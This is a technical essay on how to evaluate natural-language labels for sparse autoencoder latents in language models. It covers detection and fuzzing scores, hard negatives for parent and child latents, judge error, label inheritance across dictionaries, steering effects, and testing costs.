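The same label can score very differently on the two tests. One latent in that model fires on words such as the "is" in "this is needed", and its label describes verbs that link a subject to further information. The label scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the judge recognised such a verb when it was marked, but only 0.43 on detection, because nearly every passage contains one. A relative label needs both tests, because detection measures whether its condition picks out the right passages and fuzzing measures whether it picks out the right words. Fuzzing matters when a parent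 fires on "potatoes" and its child on "browns" in the same sentence.

### A test that the parent's label passes

Suppose the hash-brown latent in the Gemini dictionary is labeled "potatoes", like its parent latent. A perfect judge reads 100 passages on which the latent fires and 100 random ones, none of which mentions potatoes. It accepts all of the first group and rejects all of the second, so the label scores 100%. Suppose the judge instead reads, in place of the random passages, 100 on which the potato latent fires and the hash-brown latent does not. It accepts all 200 passages and is right about half of them, so the same label scores 50%, no better than chance.

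The table extends the example to two narrower labels, assuming again that the hash-brown latent does not fire on tater tots.

| Label for the hash-brown latent | Random passages as negatives | Tater-tot passages as negatives | Other potato passages as negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| "potatoes" | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| "potatoes: grated and fried" | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| "potatoes: hash browns and rösti" | 100% | 100% | 100% |

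Adding more random passages hardly helps, because very few of them activate the parent, and each one that does lowers the score by at most half a point. Fuzzing has the same weakness unless it wrongly marks some tokens that activate the parent in passages where the child does not activate.

Paulo and colleagues point out the problem themselves and suggest taking negatives from latents with similar decoder directions. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for 100 randomly chosen latents in each of eight models. They measured the judge's success by AUROC, the probability that it rates an activating passage above a non-activating one, where 0.5 is chance. In Gemma 2 2B, the average AUROC fell from 0.832 with random negatives to 0.708 with the harder ones. Across the eight models, the drop ranged from 0.08 to 0.16.

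These drops probably underestimate the problem for parents and children, because a search by decoder similarity misses a parent whose direction is nearly perpendicular to its child's. Choosing the negatives by containment instead would find that parent's passages.

A single score over easy and hard negatives can hide poor performance on the hard ones. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can find the right latent for a given concept, pools hard negatives with neutral texts in one AUROC. If an agent submitted a potato latent for the concept of hash browns, and half of the negatives were neutral texts, the AUROC would be about 0.75 even if the latent did not separate hash browns from other potatoes. Scoring each group of negatives separately would show this.

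A label's score also depends on how the positives are chosen. Suppose a parent has its child's label, and the child accounts for 19% of the parent's activity, as in the earlier example with 1,000 and 190 tokens. If the positives are sampled evenly from the parent's activity, the label scores about 60%, since the judge accepts 19 of the 100 positives and rejects all the negatives. If the positives are the parent's strongest examples and these all come from the child, the label scores 100%. Paulo and colleagues sampled positives from the whole range of activity, which exposed a label that was too narrow. That label, written from one latent's strongest examples, described buffers, things that separate or protect. A second label, written from the whole range, also covered "buff" and the name Buffy, and it raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93.

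Labels can omit the condition that defines a latent. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) identifies 540 latents in Llama 3.2 1B that fire mostly on a single language. Their labels had median scores of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, in line with Paulo and colleagues' results. Yet two of the published labels for English latents describe fragments of conversation and the structure of formal writing, and neither mentions English. The negative examples would have to include conversations in other languages to reveal the omission.

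One can also test a label by writing new texts from it and checking whether they activate the latent. This complements detection because it exposes overly broad labels without a search for negative examples. *FADE* (2025) examines published labels for Gemma Scope latents and reports that they are often close to the concept but too imprecise for texts written from them to activate the latent strongly.

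He and colleagues add a second set of texts that should not activate the latent, and score a label by the difference between the two sets' average peak activations. The second set is useful only to the extent that its texts are close to those the label describes. Under almost any label, the latent would be inactive on a text about tax law, while a text about mashed potatoes tests the label's condition. Detection is still needed because tests with written texts can miss labels that are too narrow.

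### When the judge is wrong

An imperfect judge can make a true relative label score lower than the parent's label. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of the hash-brown passages as "potatoes" but only 85% as "potatoes: hash browns and rösti", because it doesn't always recognise rösti. It rejects every random passage under both labels. The parent's label then scores 97.5% and the relative label 92.5%, so choosing the highest score would select the wrong label. If the negatives are instead other potato passages, and the judge accepts 95% of them as "potatoes" but none as hash browns, the parent's label scores 50% and the relative label 92.5%.

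Scores also depend on which models write and judge the labels. Delisle and Tan had Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small each write labels for the other to judge. For random latents, swapping the roles changed the average AUROC by at most 0.06 with random negatives and 0.02 with hard ones. But for the 100 GPT-2 latents whose removal most damaged the model's predictions, the average rose from 0.470 to 0.665. Many of these latents together reconstruct one dominant direction in the activations and differ between training runs, so they may have no clear meaning to describe. Since the swap changes both the writer and the judge, it is unclear which one caused the difference.

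Human ratings give some independent support for automatic scores. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 labels described passages that activate the latent, and the rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection. The scores are therefore reasonable for sorting good labels from bad ones, but a small difference between two scores is weak evidence that one label is better. The subtitle of *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in such scores to pipeline choices. Sampling error alone can be large, and that paper uses only ten random negatives per latent. With ten positives and ten negatives, the measured score of a label whose true score is 75% has a standard error of about ten percentage points, compared with about three for 100 of each.

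A label can also score low because the latent responds to several unrelated things, in which case no short label will predict its activations well. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) tests latents without labels. In intruder detection, a judge receives several passages that activate a latent and one that does not, and must identify the intruder. In that paper, language models' accuracy on this task correlated highly with people's. If the judge can find the intruder but fails at detection with the label, the label is probably the problem.

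Datasets with known answers can test a label without a judge. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. They labelled the latent that best separated the two classes in each task, partly to find latents whose labels did not explain their success. When that happens, either the label is wrong or the latent is responding to an accidental pattern in the dataset. For example, one of the eight latents that best indicated whether a sentence contained "living room" had a label about materials for scientific experiments.

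They then tested whether labels could be used to tell useful latents from accidental ones. OpenAI's model o1 ranked the eight latents for each of three tasks by how relevant their labels were. On two of the tasks, a classifier that used only the top-ranked latent had a higher AUROC on altered test data than one that used all eight, by 0.024 and 0.052. They concluded that the third task needed all eight latents. The labels therefore contained some useful information, though three tasks is a small sample. The words, cities and species that Peng and colleagues grouped into hierarchies would be a harder test for the labels of parent and child latents, because each group's siblings serve as negative examples.

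### When a latent may inherit a label

Song and colleagues tested whether matched latents get similar labels when a model labels them separately. They matched the 16,384 latents of two TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M, which differed only in random seed, and grouped the pairs by decoder cosine. A language model then rated how similar the two labels were, from 1 to 10, for 20 pairs in each group.

| Decoder cosine | Pairs in this range | Average label similarity (1–10) |
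|---|---|---|
| 0.07–0.11 | 34 | 1.71 |
| 0.11–0.19 | 311 | 2.19 |
| 0.19–0.34 | 975 | 3.27 |
| 0.34–0.58 | 1,423 | 4.12 |
| 0.58–1.00 | 13,640 | 8.28 |

Below a cosine of 0.58, inheriting a label would usually be a mistake. Labels mostly agree above 0.58, but that range is too wide to support a cut-off of 0.7. The average cosine over all pairs was about 0.80, so the pairs in the top range must average nearly 0.9, and their rating of 8.28 mainly describes very close matches. Finer steps between 0.6 and 1 would show where labels begin to disagree.

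Agreement between labels also isn't evidence that either is true. If two latents both respond to hash browns and both are labelled "potatoes", their labels would get an agreement rating of 10. A rating below 10 doesn't prove that the latents differ either, as the labels for GPT-2's panic latent showed. Labelling the same latent twice and rating how well the two labels agree would give the highest agreement one could expect.

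These results concern two dictionaries of equal width, where a close match is usually the same latent. Between dictionaries of different widths, one latent may be a child of the other. In the pet example, the narrow dictionary's single latent, which fires on all pets, has a cosine of 0.87 with the mid-size dictionary's dog latent. If the dog latent inherited the label, it would be called "pets", and a detection test with random negatives would not reveal the error. Across widths, a latent should inherit a label only if each of the two latents fires on nearly all of the other's tokens.

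### What a latent responds to and what it causes

Even a label that predicts every activation may be wrong about the latent's effect on the model. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a latent in Qwen3-1.7B that activated most strongly on phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They labeled it "AI self-disclaimer". Researchers often check such a label by adding the latent's decoder direction to the residual stream at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used several strengths, positive and negative, on eight questions such as "Are you sentient?", with 12 answers per question.

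| Strength of the added direction | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

If the latent caused disclaimers, adding its direction should have kept them common. Instead, they became rarer, and at +500 the model began to write about contemplation and the nature of thought. However, only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 without steering. The usual automatic check for broken text flagged none of the repetitive answers.

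The researchers consider a similar latent in Gemma 2 2B the cleaner case. Steering at a strength of −200 reduced disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% of answers and raised the share of answers that spoke as a collective "we" from 5.6% to 100%. The text remained almost as varied as normal. But subtracting a disclaimer latent's direction should reduce disclaimers, so this result partly agrees with the label. The Qwen result contradicts the label more directly but comes from damaged text. Together, the two results show that steering can have effects that a label does not predict, but not how often this happens. A screen of 50 Qwen latents found no further coherent case. The labels also came from texts generated for the study, and examples from a broad corpus might have suggested different ones.

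A child can likewise fire on a narrower set of inputs than its parent without having a narrower version of its parent's effect. Peng and colleagues' rearranged sum shows how. Suppose one dictionary has perpendicular directions $a_p$ for potatoes and $a_c$ for hash browns. A second dictionary can produce the same reconstructions, with the same active tokens, if the child's direction is $a_c-a_p$ and the parent fires more strongly to compensate. "Potatoes: hash browns" describes when the child fires equally well in both dictionaries. But adding the child's direction alone moves the model towards hash browns in the first, while in the second it also moves the model away from potatoes, because the parent's activation doesn't increase to compensate.

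Absorption causes the reverse problem. Zeroing the latent for the word "short" in Gemma 2 2B weakened the model's preference for the letter S, although a label based on the latent's inputs would mention only the word. Sometimes a latent's inputs and outputs do narrow together, as with Bricken and colleagues' latents for "the", whose narrower versions promoted narrower sets of words. Only an intervention can establish whether this happens for a given pair.

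Paulo and colleagues' intervention scoring can test whether a label describes a latent's effect on the model's output. The language model writes text with and without the intervention, and the score is how much more likely a judge finds the label after reading the steered text than the unsteered text. One latent in Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words about reputation, yet its input label scored only 0.6 on detection. Across latents, fuzzing and intervention scores had a slight negative correlation, so a good score on one doesn't predict a good score on the other.

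To test a child latent's label, a researcher could steer with the parent and the child separately and ask a judge which of their two labels fits each resulting text. Both interventions should be set so that they shift the model's output by the same amount, because a strong enough push makes almost any latent's effect easy to recognise. The tests should also cover several steering strengths and include a check for repetitive text.

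### What testing costs

Scoring a label costs far more than writing it. Paulo and colleagues estimated that Llama 3.1 70B could label a million latents for $200. Scoring 100,000 latents on 100 passages each would cost:

| Test | Judge: Llama 70B | Judge: Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, cheaper version | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | $18,700 | $219,100 |

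At these prices, detection and fuzzing for a million latents would cost about $12,600 with Llama, 63 times the $200 for the labels. The $200 may be too low, because the explainer reads 40 examples of 32 tokens per latent, and this input alone would cost about $430 per million latents at the price implied by the scoring figures. Scoring would still cost much more than labeling. For 540 latents, the number in Andrylie and colleagues' set, both tests together would cost about $7 with Llama and $63 with Claude.

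Hard negatives make detection more expensive because its cost grows with the number of passages. With 50 passages from each of four groups (the child's own, parent-only, sibling and random), detection would cost about 1.2 cents per child with Llama, or roughly $1,350 for the 114,762 parent-child pairs in the widest Gemini dictionary, not counting the cost of running the model to find the passages. A small embedding model can do a cheaper first pass by ranking passages by their similarity to the label, for about $50 per 100,000 latents. Its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with the human ratings, so it can filter out the worst labels but not choose between close ones.

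Song and colleagues expect consistent latents to spare researchers from interpreting each new dictionary from scratch. Inheriting labels does save human effort, but the total savings are limited because each inherited label still needs a test on its new latent, and testing takes more resources than labeling.
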